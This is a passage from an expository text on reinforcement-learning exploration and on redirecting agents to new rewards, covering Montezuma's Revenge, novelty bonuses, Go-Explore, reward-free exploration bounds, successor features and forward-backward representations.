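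The random agent's success also shows that the chain underestimates how often random play reaches the key in this game. Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado (2026), *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. If only one of two actions were right at each decision, random play would succeed about once in $10^{21}$ episodes. But many routes lead to the key and the player can recover from most detours, so the number of decisions alone is a poor guide to the odds.

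### Key, sword or both

Turner and Tadepalli next consider an algorithm that can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. All the item rewards are positive and different, so finishing with nothing is never best. They conclude that if the agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards then makes the agent leave for the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable away from the first room.

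The problem arises because the agent can hold both the key and the sword. The table shows what the agent earns when the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, and what it earns when those values are swapped.

| Key, sword | Stay with the key | Leave and hold both | Leave and hold only the sword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2, 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

If the agent can hold both the key and the sword, it does best to leave both before and after the swap for every pair of positive rewards, because the two items together are always worth more than the key alone. The swap therefore doesn't change whether the agent should leave, and the algorithm is retargetable only in the trivial way that a process that always chooses the cherry is.

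The argument works if the agent can finish with only one of the two items. This may be the case, because Burda and colleagues point out that opening a door uses up a key. An agent that uses its only key on the way out, and finds no other in the three rooms, has to choose between key and sword. The argument would also work if one of the rewards could be negative. With 5 for the key and −2 for the sword, the agent has no reason to fetch the sword until the rewards are swapped.

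For the whole level, Turner and Tadepalli consider Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with distant rewards. They say it is "probably" good at exploring under their item rewards too, and hence more retargetable than DQN. They again base this on what the algorithm did under the normal score.

In Turner and Tadepalli's most demanding example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the initial state and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. They then swap the rewards for the initial state and the end of the game, so the agent should now play to the end. Standing still no longer earns anything, so the agent may well start to wander. But until it finishes the game once, it cannot distinguish the new reward from a reward of 0 everywhere, so the swap alone cannot teach it to play to the end. Turner and Tadepalli think most algorithms of the time would fail here,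 while one that explored enough would succeed.

### Rewarding the agent for novelty

To find distant rewards, an agent needs an incentive to visit states where it has earned nothing so far. One option is to add a bonus for unfamiliar states, so the agent trains on $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the reward from the environment and $i_t$ is the bonus. In an environment with few states, the agent can count visits and set the bonus to, say, $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. In an Atari game, almost every screen is slightly different, so most counts would be 0 or 1.

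Burda and colleagues replaced the count with random network distillation, or RND. It uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers. A predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent has visited to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the remaining error,

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

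The error is small for screens like those the predictor has often trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The numbers are meaningless and serve only to give the predictor something to learn that takes practice on each kind of screen.

Earlier methods often based the bonus on the error in predicting the next screen, which can trap an agent in front of anything random, such as a television showing static. The prediction never improves, so the bonus never runs out. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in a comparison that used sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent with a next-screen bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door, and it scored 400. RND avoids this trap because the target network always gives the same output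 for the same screen.

RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same kind of agent without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. One run in a longer experiment visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and reached 17,500. One of the agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game's reward, found 21 rooms. This result is the most relevant to redirection, because an agent like this would come across any new reward the designers put in those rooms.

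An RND agent would still miss rewards that require giving up immediate points. The last room of the level is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, so the agent must save two keys by walking past doors it could open for points. Burda and colleagues found that RND agents rarely did this, and concluded that the method handles short-term decisions but not coordinated plans over long periods.

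Another remedy for the television problem is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error, since predictions of static don't improve. Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to scale up. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a version that made progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million.

### Returning first and exploring afterwards

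Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons, which they call detachment and derailment. In detachment, the bonus for a place runs out as the agent visits it. An agent that explores half of one maze and then drifts into another may use up the bonus along the route to where it stopped in the first, forget that route, and have no incentive to go back. In derailment, the agent does try to go back, but its random exploratory actions take it off the route. In the chain, an agent that knows every correct choice but acts with $\epsilon = 0.1$ gets through 20 choices 36 per cent of the time and 100 choices 0.6 per cent of the time.

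Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places and the routes to them. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that shrink to the same image as one place, or cell. It then repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, returns there without any random actions, explores at random from that point, and adds any new cells it finds to the archive. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a neural network to imitate it reliably in a version of the game with some randomness.

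Returning to places in the archive greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to finish the chain. Suppose the program picks uniformly among these places and tries one random action from there. With $k$ places in the archive, it takes $2k$ attempts on average to get one step further, because the program has to pick both the furthest place and the correct action. Over all 20 steps, this adds up to an average of 420 attempts with no reward needed along the way, compared with about a million for random play from the start.

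On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points with the shrunken images. When the researchers defined cells by the player's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand, the average rose to 666,474, and the best run passed 18 million. These scores depend on exploring a game without randomness and on being able to restore any earlier state of the emulator, so the agent did not have to play its way back. *First return, then explore* (2020), the updated account of the work, adds a version that instead trains a policy to return to a chosen cell. This version also beat human performance, but in tests that used the cells built from knowledge of the game.

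### Where the game stands in 2026

Getting out of the first room is no longer a serious obstacle when the simulator can restore earlier states. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game at once, each playing mostly at random. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the most reward so far, using the highest RND error to break ties. A second phase trains policies on the best routes. These policies averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions and no game-specific knowledge, and the best of the ten runs reached 263,111. Exploration failed when Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using the RND error to choose survivors.

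A high score under the game's own reward doesn't show how easily engineers could redirect the search to a new one. Mhammedi and Cohan's program ranks copies by reward first and deletes branches with no surviving copies, so engineers would probably have to run it again for a new reward. Go-Explore's archive keeps a route to every cell it has found, including those that earned nothing. In principle, engineers could search the archive for cells that earn the new reward, as long as that reward depends on something the cells distinguish.

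Hints about the game can also account for part of a result. *TopoExplore* (2026) extends a search like Go-Explore's with cues about doors and keys and a bonus based on the shape of the explored region. In logs from a test with 200 random seeds on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the gain is associated with the cues and not with the shape bonus, but the control experiment that would settle this has not yet been run.

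Nobody can restore a real robot arm and its bin of parts to an exact earlier state thousands of times a day, so results without resets matter more for the arm, but they are much weaker. Lintunen and Machado tested an agent called Wayfarer that learns from one continuous stream of play. It learns skills that change slowly varying features of what it sees, such as which region it is in, and then chooses among whole skills as well as single actions. It reaches the first key using a handful of skills. After 6 per cent of the training in *Private Eye*, another Atari game, one skill led to an item about 600 correct decisions away.

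Wayfarer did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* than the other agents in the comparison, but no better than the human reference score. In *Pitfall!*, where treasures are very sparse, it learned to cross puddles and jump over holes but did not get a positive score. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent with a single stream of experience that has. As with DQN's score of zero, the score alone doesn't show whether the agent never reached a treasure or reached one and failed to learn from it.

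## How much exploration is enough for every reward

If the reward is going to change, the agent's experience has to cover more than the route to the current reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how many episodes an agent must play without any reward before its data are good enough to compute a policy for any reward chosen later. They call this phase of play reward-free exploration.

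### Two phases and one guarantee

In the exploration phase, the agent plays episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy from the records without taking another step. It does not use any policy it learned earlier for a different reward.

The theory replaces the discount factor with a fixed episode length of $H$ steps, called the horizon. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an episode can earn at most $H$. Let $V^*(r)$ be the best expected total under reward function $r$, and $V^{\pi}(r)$ the expected total of policy $\pi$. The guarantee is

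$$P\left(\text{for every } r:\; V^*(r) - V^{\hat\pi_r}(r) \le \epsilon\right) \ge 1 - p,$$

where $\hat\pi_r$ is the policy the agent computes for $r$, $\epsilon$ is the loss the designers will tolerate, and $p$ is the probability of failure they will tolerate.

The guarantee is strong because "for every $r$" is inside the probability. If exploration goes well, the same records work for all rewards, even one that someone designs after studying the records for weak points.

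The row of six squares needs very little exploration. The agent can step left or right from four squares, so there are eight transitions, and trying each one once is enough if the agent knows that steps always succeed. When outcomes are random, the agent has to try each action many times to estimate the probabilities, and it first has to reach a place where it can take that action.

### Reaching the states, then planning

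Jin and colleagues' algorithm first learns to reach every state. For each state $s$ and step $h$, it sets a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is the one most likely to be in $s$ at that step. The agent trains on this reward with EULER, an existing algorithm that favours actions it has seldom tried, and keeps the policies EULER produces during training. These policies aren't trained to choose well once they reach $s$, so the algorithm replaces their choice at step $h$ with a random action.

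Once the agent has done this for all $SH$ combinations, it collects its data. For each new episode, it draws one of the stored policies at random, follows it and records what happens. It then estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If it took an action 200 times in some state and landed in a particular next state 50 times, the estimate is 0.25. Once the reward is specified, any standard planning method can compute a policy from these estimates, for example by working backwards from the last step.

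Mixing the policies gives a precise form of coverage. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that a recorded episode contains action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $P_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the same probability under policy $\pi$. For every state that some policy can reach often enough,

$$\max_{\pi,a} \frac{P_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH.$$

A random draw picks a policy trained for the right state and step with probability $1/(SH)$, and that policy tries the right action with probability $1/A$. The factor of 2 allows for imperfect training. In the chain of 20 choices, random play takes the correct last action about once in a million episodes. The chain has 21 states (20 choice points and one for having failed) and two actions, so by the bound, at least one recorded episode in 1,680 includes the correct last action.

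The same kind of ratio measures whether data from another source are good enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Steier (2026), contrasts coverage that an agent builds by exploring beforehand with coverage that an offline algorithm inherits from its data. The offline ratio compares the data with the states that the target policy visits. If a robot arm's records contain nothing about a box to its left, the ratio for a policy that uses the box is infinite, and more records of the same kind won't help. Jin and colleagues' exploration phase keeps the ratio finite for every policy at once, because nobody yet knows which one the agent will need.

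With enough episodes, the estimated transitions predict the total reward of every policy under every reward function to within $\epsilon$. The policy the planner picks is then at most $3\epsilon$ worse than the best one, because the estimate may be $\epsilon$ too low for the best policy and $\epsilon$ too high for the chosen one, and the planner may stop $\epsilon$ short of the optimum under the estimated transitions.

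### States the agent can ignore

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect useful data about them. In an example from Jin and colleagues, even the best policy for reaching one state gets there only once in a million episodes. Their proof leaves out such states because these states can contribute almost nothing to the expected total reward.

Suppose no policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ with probability greater than $\delta$. The rewards from that point on add up to at most $H$, so they contribute at most $\delta H$ to any policy's expected return. There are at most $SH$ such pairs of state and step, which together contribute at most $\delta S H^2$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$, which makes this bound $\epsilon/2$.

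With 100 states, ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the cut-off is one episode in 40,000, measured under the best policy for reaching the state rather than the agent's own behaviour. A random player of *Montezuma's Revenge* rarely finds the key, but a good policy can fetch it reliably, so the agent cannot ignore the key.

The argument depends on the limit of 1 for each reward. Suppose a designer later assigns a reward of a million to a state that the best policy reaches once in 50,000 episodes. That state is worth an average of 20 per episode, but the records may not contain it. The designer could divide all rewards by a million to fit the theorem, but would then have to divide $\epsilon$ by a million too. Because the amount of exploration grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, the agent would need $10^{12}$ times as much. A very large penalty on a rare accident causes the same problem.

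### Why every reward costs more than one

Leaving out logarithms and constants, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{S^2AH^5}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^4AH^7}{\epsilon}$$

episodes of exploration. They also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. Later work closed the gap in $H$. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) credit Ménard and colleagues (2021) with an algorithm that needs about $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$, and prove that no algorithm can do better if the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The third factor of $H$ appears because the agent then has a separate set of transitions to learn for every step.

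For a single reward, the corresponding figure is $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$. Serving every reward takes $S$ times as much exploration because of how errors in the estimates combine.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 next states, each with probability 0.01, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. It has seen each next state about 100 times, some 90 times and others 110. Someone then assigns a reward of 1 to 50 of these states and 0 to the rest, so the action's true value is 0.5. If they chose the 50 states without looking at the agent's counts, the overcounts and undercounts mostly cancel, and the agent's estimate is typically off by about 0.004. If they chose the 50 states with the highest counts, the errors add up, and the estimate is about 0.04 too high. The agent would then prefer this action to one that always gives a reward of 0.52.

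A guarantee for every reward has to cover the second case, where the error is ten times larger. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so offsetting that tenfold increase takes 100 times as many trials, which is one factor of $S$.

Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses the same idea. They put many states with nearly uniform unknown transitions at the bottom of a tree whose branches the agent already knows. A reward can be chosen to make the agent go to any one of these states, where it needs to know the transitions to act well. Since the agent doesn't know in advance which state that will be, it has to learn the transitions at all of them accurately.

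### Exploring where the errors are largest

Training a separate policy for each state and step is a roundabout way to collect data. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replaced it with one calculation that the agent repeats after each episode. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, keeps an upper limit $E_h(s,a)$ on how wrong its value estimates could be, whatever the policy or reward. Without discounting, the limit is

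$$E_h(s,a) = \min\left(H-h,\; (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\right).$$

Here $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, $\hat p_h$ is its current estimate of the transition probabilities, and $\beta$ grows slowly with the number of visits. The square root accounts for uncertainty about the next state, and the sum adds the uncertainty from later steps. An action the agent has never tried gets the largest possible value, $H-h$.

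The agent always takes the action with the largest $E$, so it heads for states where its estimates could be most wrong, even if they are many steps away. It stops when the largest $E$ at the starting state falls to $\epsilon/2$. It can then undervalue the best policy by at most $\epsilon/2$ and overvalue the policy it chooses by at most $\epsilon/2$, so the chosen policy is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best one. Jin and colleagues fix the number of episodes in advance, whereas RF-UCRL can stop early if the environment is easy.

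In the worst case, RF-UCRL needs about $(SAH^4/\epsilon^2)(\log(1/p) + S)$ episodes, where $p$ is the probability of failure. Because the extra $S$ is added to $\log(1/p)$ rather than multiplied by it, making $p$ much smaller requires relatively few additional episodes when there are many states.

### A fixed list of tasks

Designers seldom need good policies for every possible reward. They may have, say, 100 jobs for a robot arm. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) studied this case in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent explores without rewards and must then produce good policies for $N$ tasks.

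The UCBZero algorithm runs Q-learning with every reward set to 0, so the agent's only incentive is a novelty bonus based on visit counts. It then replays the records once for each task, using that task's rewards. It needs at most about $SAH^5\log N/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which is linear in $S$.

The logarithm appears because the probability that the records are misleading for one particular reward falls exponentially as the agent collects more data. With $N$ rewards, the probability that the records are misleading for at least one is at most $N$ times as large. About $\log N$ times as much data makes up for that, so going from 100 rewards to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm.

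This reasoning requires the tasks to be on the list before anyone looks at the data. When designers watch a robot exploit a badly written reward and then rewrite it, their new reward depends partly on what the old data led the agent to do. Jin and colleagues had this sort of trial and error in mind, and their guarantee covers it. A guarantee for a fixed list covers it only if the list already contains every version the designers might try.

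The amount of exploration needed also depends on how the agent learns the rewards. Jin and colleagues give it a formula for each reward. Zhang and colleagues give it only a sample of the reward for each recorded step, which may be noisy, such as a score from a person who is not always consistent. The agent then has to estimate $N$ reward functions as well as the transitions. Zhang and colleagues proved that the $\log N$ factor is unavoidable in this setting, so no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

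With exact formulas, the exploration needed levels off as the number of rewards $M$ grows. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a lower bound in which the factor for $M$ rewards is the smaller of $\log M$ and $S$. With 100 states, $\log M$ reaches 100 only at about $10^{43}$ rewards, far more than anyone could write down one by one. But the simple rule "give a reward of 1 for being in any of these states" defines $2^{100}$ rewards, one for each set of states, and the logarithm of that number is about 69. A designer who wants to be able to choose any set of target states therefore needs nearly as much exploration as one who wants to cover every reward.

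Chen and Zhang's algorithm is for designers who can list the rewards before exploration begins. In each episode, it picks one reward at random and follows an optimistic policy for it, but uses the resulting transitions for all the rewards. It then picks a reward more often if optimistic and cautious estimates of the policy's performance are still far apart. This takes about $SAH^3\log M/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

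### An example with 100 states

The table gives the number of episodes from each formula for 100 states, four actions, ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is 5 per cent of the largest possible total reward. The calculations leave out constants and all logarithms except that of the number of rewards.

| Rewards | Known while exploring | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 1.6 million |
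| 100 | yes | $SAH^3\log M/\epsilon^2$ | 7.4 million |
| 100 | no | $SAH^5\log N/\epsilon^2$ | 740 million |
| 100 | no | $(SAH^3/\epsilon^2 + S^2AH^4/\epsilon)\log N$ | 3.7 billion |
| every | no | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 160 million |

Learning each reward separately from scratch takes 1.6 million episodes, so learning 100 rewards this way takes as many episodes as exploring once for every possible reward. On these formulas, reward-free exploration takes fewer episodes in total once the number of rewards exceeds the number of states. If the designers can name all 100 rewards in advance, Chen and Zhang's method needs far fewer episodes than either approach.

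The two bounds for 100 unknown rewards are larger than the bound for every reward, even though 100 rewards cannot be harder to serve than every reward. This is because they are upper bounds for particular algorithms, and both are looser here than the bound for every reward. The first, for UCBZero, is loose because of its factor of $H^5$. The second is Ridel and Cohen's, as Chen and Zhang restate it. Its first term is small, but its second, which covers the initial search for a good exploration policy, is 500 times as large in this example. The first term is the larger one only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$, which is 0.001 here. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm improves on a 2024 algorithm by Li and colleagues, for which the corresponding threshold is about $10^{-11}$.

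These formulas are more useful for showing how the required number of episodes grows than for forecasting it. Halving $\epsilon$, for instance, quadruples the number. One reason they forecast poorly is that the logarithmic factors can be enormous. Chen and Zhang's theorem multiplies the 7.4 million by the fourth power of a logarithm, a factor of about 33,000 if the designers accept a 5 per cent risk of failure. The formulas also describe the worst environment of a given size. At ten seconds an episode, a robot arm would take 51 years to run 160 million episodes.

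### When there are too many states to count

A formula that depends on the number of states $S$ is of no use for camera images, so the agent has to assume that what it learns in one state applies to similar ones. The simplest such assumption is that the environment is a linear MDP. The designers supply $d$ numbers, called features, for each state-action pair, and the reward and transition probabilities must both be linear functions of these features.

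Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, showed that about $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes are then enough, however many states there are. Their agent rewards itself for visiting combinations of features it is still uncertain about. However, "every reward" here means only rewards that are linear in the features. If the features don't distinguish a key from a sword, the guarantee doesn't cover a reward for finding one but not the other.

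The assumption about transitions is essential. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, that only the optimal values $Q^*$ are linear in the features, and built an environment where any reward-free algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $2^H$. The environment is a tree in which each choice leads to a new branch. Near the bottom, only one of $2^{H-2}$ choices leads to a special state, where one of two actions leads to the good ending.

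An agent that plays $2^H/100$ episodes, which is more than 10 million when $H = 30$, has at most a 4 per cent chance of having found the special state. If it hasn't found that state, it has to guess which of the two actions is right, because the reward function it receives afterwards doesn't contain that information.

In deterministic environments like this one, an agent that sees the reward while exploring needs only polynomially many episodes. So does a reward-free agent with a simulator that it can set to any state, because it can put the simulator in the special state and try both actions. Linear values therefore help an agent that sees the reward as it explores, but without such a simulator they are little help in collecting data before the reward is known.

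In linear MDPs, on the other hand, not knowing the reward may require no extra exploration, as Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) state in the title of *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*. This is compatible with the extra factor of $S$ for tables. A table of states and actions is itself a linear MDP, with one feature for each pair, so the linear class includes the tables in which serving every reward takes that extra exploration. If one known reward is just as hard in the worst case, there must be other linear MDPs in which even one reward takes that much exploration. The gap closes because the worst case for a known reward is harder in linear MDPs than in tables.

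Recent work has reduced the requirements for exploration and relaxed the assumptions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a method for linear MDPs that needs about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes and explores in only $H$ batches. If each episode has ten steps, engineers would load new exploration policies onto the robots ten times instead of after every episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory to kernel methods. These replace the fixed list of features with a measure of how similar two situations are, and they can represent curved relationships. For several agents exploring in parallel, *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns the transitions in $H$ rounds with a polynomial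 number of agents.

### Deep networks and worlds without a restart

None of these theorems covers the deep networks that most practical agents use. Steier warns that using the number of feature-like outputs in a network's last layers as $d$ breaks the assumption behind the linear bounds and can produce misleading confidence, because nothing ensures that the transitions are linear in those outputs. He suggests fitting linear value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether their errors on fresh data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate. Passing this check would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the features are adequate, especially for states that a random policy never reaches.

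The theorems also measure exploration in episodes and assume that the agent returns to the start before each one. This is a much weaker assumption than Go-Explore's, that the agent can restore any earlier state. For the robot arm, it means a person has to put the parts back in the bin between episodes. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that later researchers saw the need for a "restart button" as a limitation of Fiechter's 1994 algorithm, which their own algorithm builds on.

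If an agent can't be reset or retrace its steps, it may never be able to explore enough for every reward. Suppose it has a single life and must choose between two doors, each of which locks behind it. Whichever door it takes, its records will contain nothing about what is behind the other. If the reward turns out to be there, the agent can't reach it, and no one can use its records to plan for another agent that could.

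## Learning values for many rewards at once

After exploring without a reward, an agent still has to plan afresh each time the designers give it one, unless it does that work in advance. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) points out that, in principle, one could list every possible reward up to some precision and train a policy for each. This is impractical because an environment with 100 states and ten possible rewards per state would need up to $10^{100}$ policies. Practical methods instead rely on the fact that the values for all these rewards depend on where the agent will go.

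### Counting future visits

An agent that always steps left from square 3 in the row of six squares lands on square 2 and then on the key. With a discount factor of 0.9, this counts as 1 visit to square 2 and 0.9 of a visit to square 1. The successor representation is a table of these discounted counts for every starting state and action:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s^+) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\, p^\pi_k(s^+ \mid s,a).$$

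Here $p^\pi_k(s^+ \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the agent lands on $s^+$ at its $k$-th step if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The value of the policy is then the number of expected visits to each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states:

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s^+} M^\pi(s,a,s^+)\, r(s^+).$$

This is the ordinary definition of return with the terms grouped by state instead of by time. If the key gives a reward of 1, stepping left from square 3 has a value of 0.9. If the designers move the reward to the sword, the counts stay the same and the value drops to 0, because this policy never visits square 6. The agent can compute the new value without taking a step or updating any weights.

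The counts give the value of "always step left" under any reward, but they don't give the best policy for that reward. The agent can improve on that policy a little by comparing first steps, assuming it steps left from then on. With the reward on the sword, this helps only on square 5, where a step right reaches the sword at once. From squares 2, 3 and 4, both first steps are worth 0.

### Successor features and a small library of policies

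A table with an entry for every state is no use for camera images. Successor features replace the visits to each state with totals of a few chosen features. The designers pick $d$ features $\phi(s)$ and assume that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = \phi(s)\cdot w$. Since the weights $w$ are the same at every step, they come outside the sum:

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1})\cdot w\right] = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1})\right].$$

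The agent can learn $\psi$ much as it learns ordinary values, because the total from the current state equals the features of the next state plus $\gamma$ times the total from that next state. When the reward changes, only $w$ changes. If nobody has written the reward as a formula, the agent can estimate $w$ by linear regression on examples of states and their rewards.

In the row of squares, let the first feature be 1 on the key's square and the second be 1 on the sword's, with both 0 elsewhere. The agent has stored $\psi$ for two policies, "always step left" and "always step right". Generalized policy improvement, or GPI, picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

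$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The table shows the calculation on square 3 for three weight vectors. With the first, only the sword gives a reward. With the second, the key gives a reward of 1 and the sword gives 1.3. With the third, each gives a reward of −1.

| First step, then policy | $\psi$ (key, sword) | $w=(0,\,1)$ | $w=(1,\,1.3)$ | $w=(-1,\,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
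| Left, then always left | (0.90, 0) | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Right, then always left | (0.73, 0) | 0 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Left, then always right | (0, 0.66) | 0.66 | 0.85 | −0.66 |
| Right, then always right | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 1.05 | −0.81 |

With the first weight vector, the agent goes right and fetches the sword. It also goes right with the second, because the sword is worth the longer walk. But on square 2 the key is worth 1 and the sword only 0.95, so the agent would step left from there, and neither stored policy behaves this way.

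In the third case, the least bad option on square 3 is to step left and then head right, so the agent moves to square 2. There it recalculates, finds that another step left would give a reward of −1, and returns to square 3. It moves between these two squares forever and never touches either object. This is the best possible behaviour under this reward, even though each stored policy leads straight to one of the objects.

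If the stored totals are exact, GPI does at least as well as every policy in the library from every state. It may still be far from optimal if the library has no suitable policy. For example, an agent that had stored only "always step left" would be no better able than before to reach the sword when the reward moved there.

GPI also has to search the library, which takes longer the more policies it contains. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a strict standard for zero-shot methods, "instant extraction", which requires that the computation needed to produce a policy not grow with the number of stored behaviours. GPI doesn't meet this standard, but they don't rule it out as a zero-shot method, because the search only selects among behaviours the agent already has.

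### A torch that the features leave out

Suppose square 4 has always held a torch, and the designers now want the agent to keep passing it. They set a reward of 1 for every step onto square 4 and 0 for everything else. Both features are 0 on square 4, so the regression returns $w = (0, 0)$ and the agent estimates a value of 0 for every action. It therefore has no reason to prefer the best policy, which is to step onto and off square 4 forever and is worth 5.26 from square 3.

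If the reward also included 1 for the key, the regression would return $w = (1, 0)$ and the agent would walk to the key, for a return of 0.9. Nothing in the agent's own estimates would look wrong, so the designers could detect the problem only by checking how well the weighted features fit the rewards.

With a third feature for square 4, GPI would get the full 5.26 from the same two stored policies, because at each square one of them goes past the torch soon enough to make the right step look best. But adding the feature would require learning its totals from the records, which is more training after the reward has changed.

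### Giving the network the goal or the reward

One way to avoid choosing features is to train a single network that takes the task as an extra input. A goal-conditioned value function $Q(s,a,g)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the only reward is for reaching $g$. After training on many goals, the network can give values for either "square 1" or "square 6". If every future task is to reach some state, this is probably the right tool, as Ollivier (2025) also says in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*. But the network has no input for "reach the box but keep off the tray", or for a reward that rises smoothly with speed.

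A network can accept such tasks if its input describes a whole reward function. A reward function has one number per state, which is far too many to input directly, so it must first be compressed into a short code. Di Ventura and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One, Functional Reward Encoding, trains an encoder to turn a sample of states and their rewards into a vector. It trains the encoder on goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards from random neural networks, then trains value functions and policies that take the vector as input.

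Hilbert representations place states in a space where distance equals the number of steps between them, and reward movement in a given direction. In the row of squares, the squares' numbers form such a space. The direction $+1$ rewards every step right, and the direction $-1$ rewards every step left. These directions cover the key and the sword but not the torch.

Compression gives some different rewards the same code. The network produces only one set of values per code, so if two rewards share a code but have different optimal values, it must be wrong about at least one of them. How much this matters in practice depends on whether rewards that share a code are also maximised by similar behaviour.

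Universal successor features combine the extra input with the structure of successor features. Instead of a library, the agent learns one function $\psi(s,a,w)$, which gives the feature totals for the policy that is best for weights $w$. The policy for a new reward is then

$$\pi_w(s) = \arg\max_a\ \psi(s,a,w)\cdot w.$$

Training draws random weights, works out what the policy for those weights would do next, and moves $\psi$ towards the next state's features plus the discounted feature totals from there. If training is perfect, the result is optimal for every reward that is linear in the features. No search is necessary, but someone must still supply the features. Touati and colleagues compared ten ways to obtain them and found that most gave inconsistent results.

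### Forward-backward representations

The forward-backward representation, or FB, learns the features and the values together. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from the successor representation and split it into two learned functions. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will go from state $s$ after action $a$. The backward function $B(s^+)$ summarises how the agent can arrive at $s^+$. Each returns a list of $d$ numbers. The vector $z$, also of length $d$, describes the task, and each $z$ has its own policy $\pi_z$. FB requires two things for every $z$:

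$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) = F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\ F(s,a,z)\cdot z.$$

Here $\rho(s^+)$ is the share of training records about state $s^+$. In continuous spaces, the chance of returning to exactly the same state is usually zero, so the successor measure replaces the table. It gives the discounted time the agent will spend in each region.

Once the reward arrives, the agent computes a task vector, which is the average of $B(s)r(s)$ over the data:

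$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right].$$

It then follows $\pi_{z_r}$. To see why this works, multiply the visits by the rewards and add them up. The factor $F$ doesn't depend on $s^+$, so it comes outside the sum, and what remains inside is exactly $z_r$:

$$Q^{\pi_{z_r}}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s^+} F(s,a,z_r)\cdot B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+)\,r(s^+) = F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r.$$

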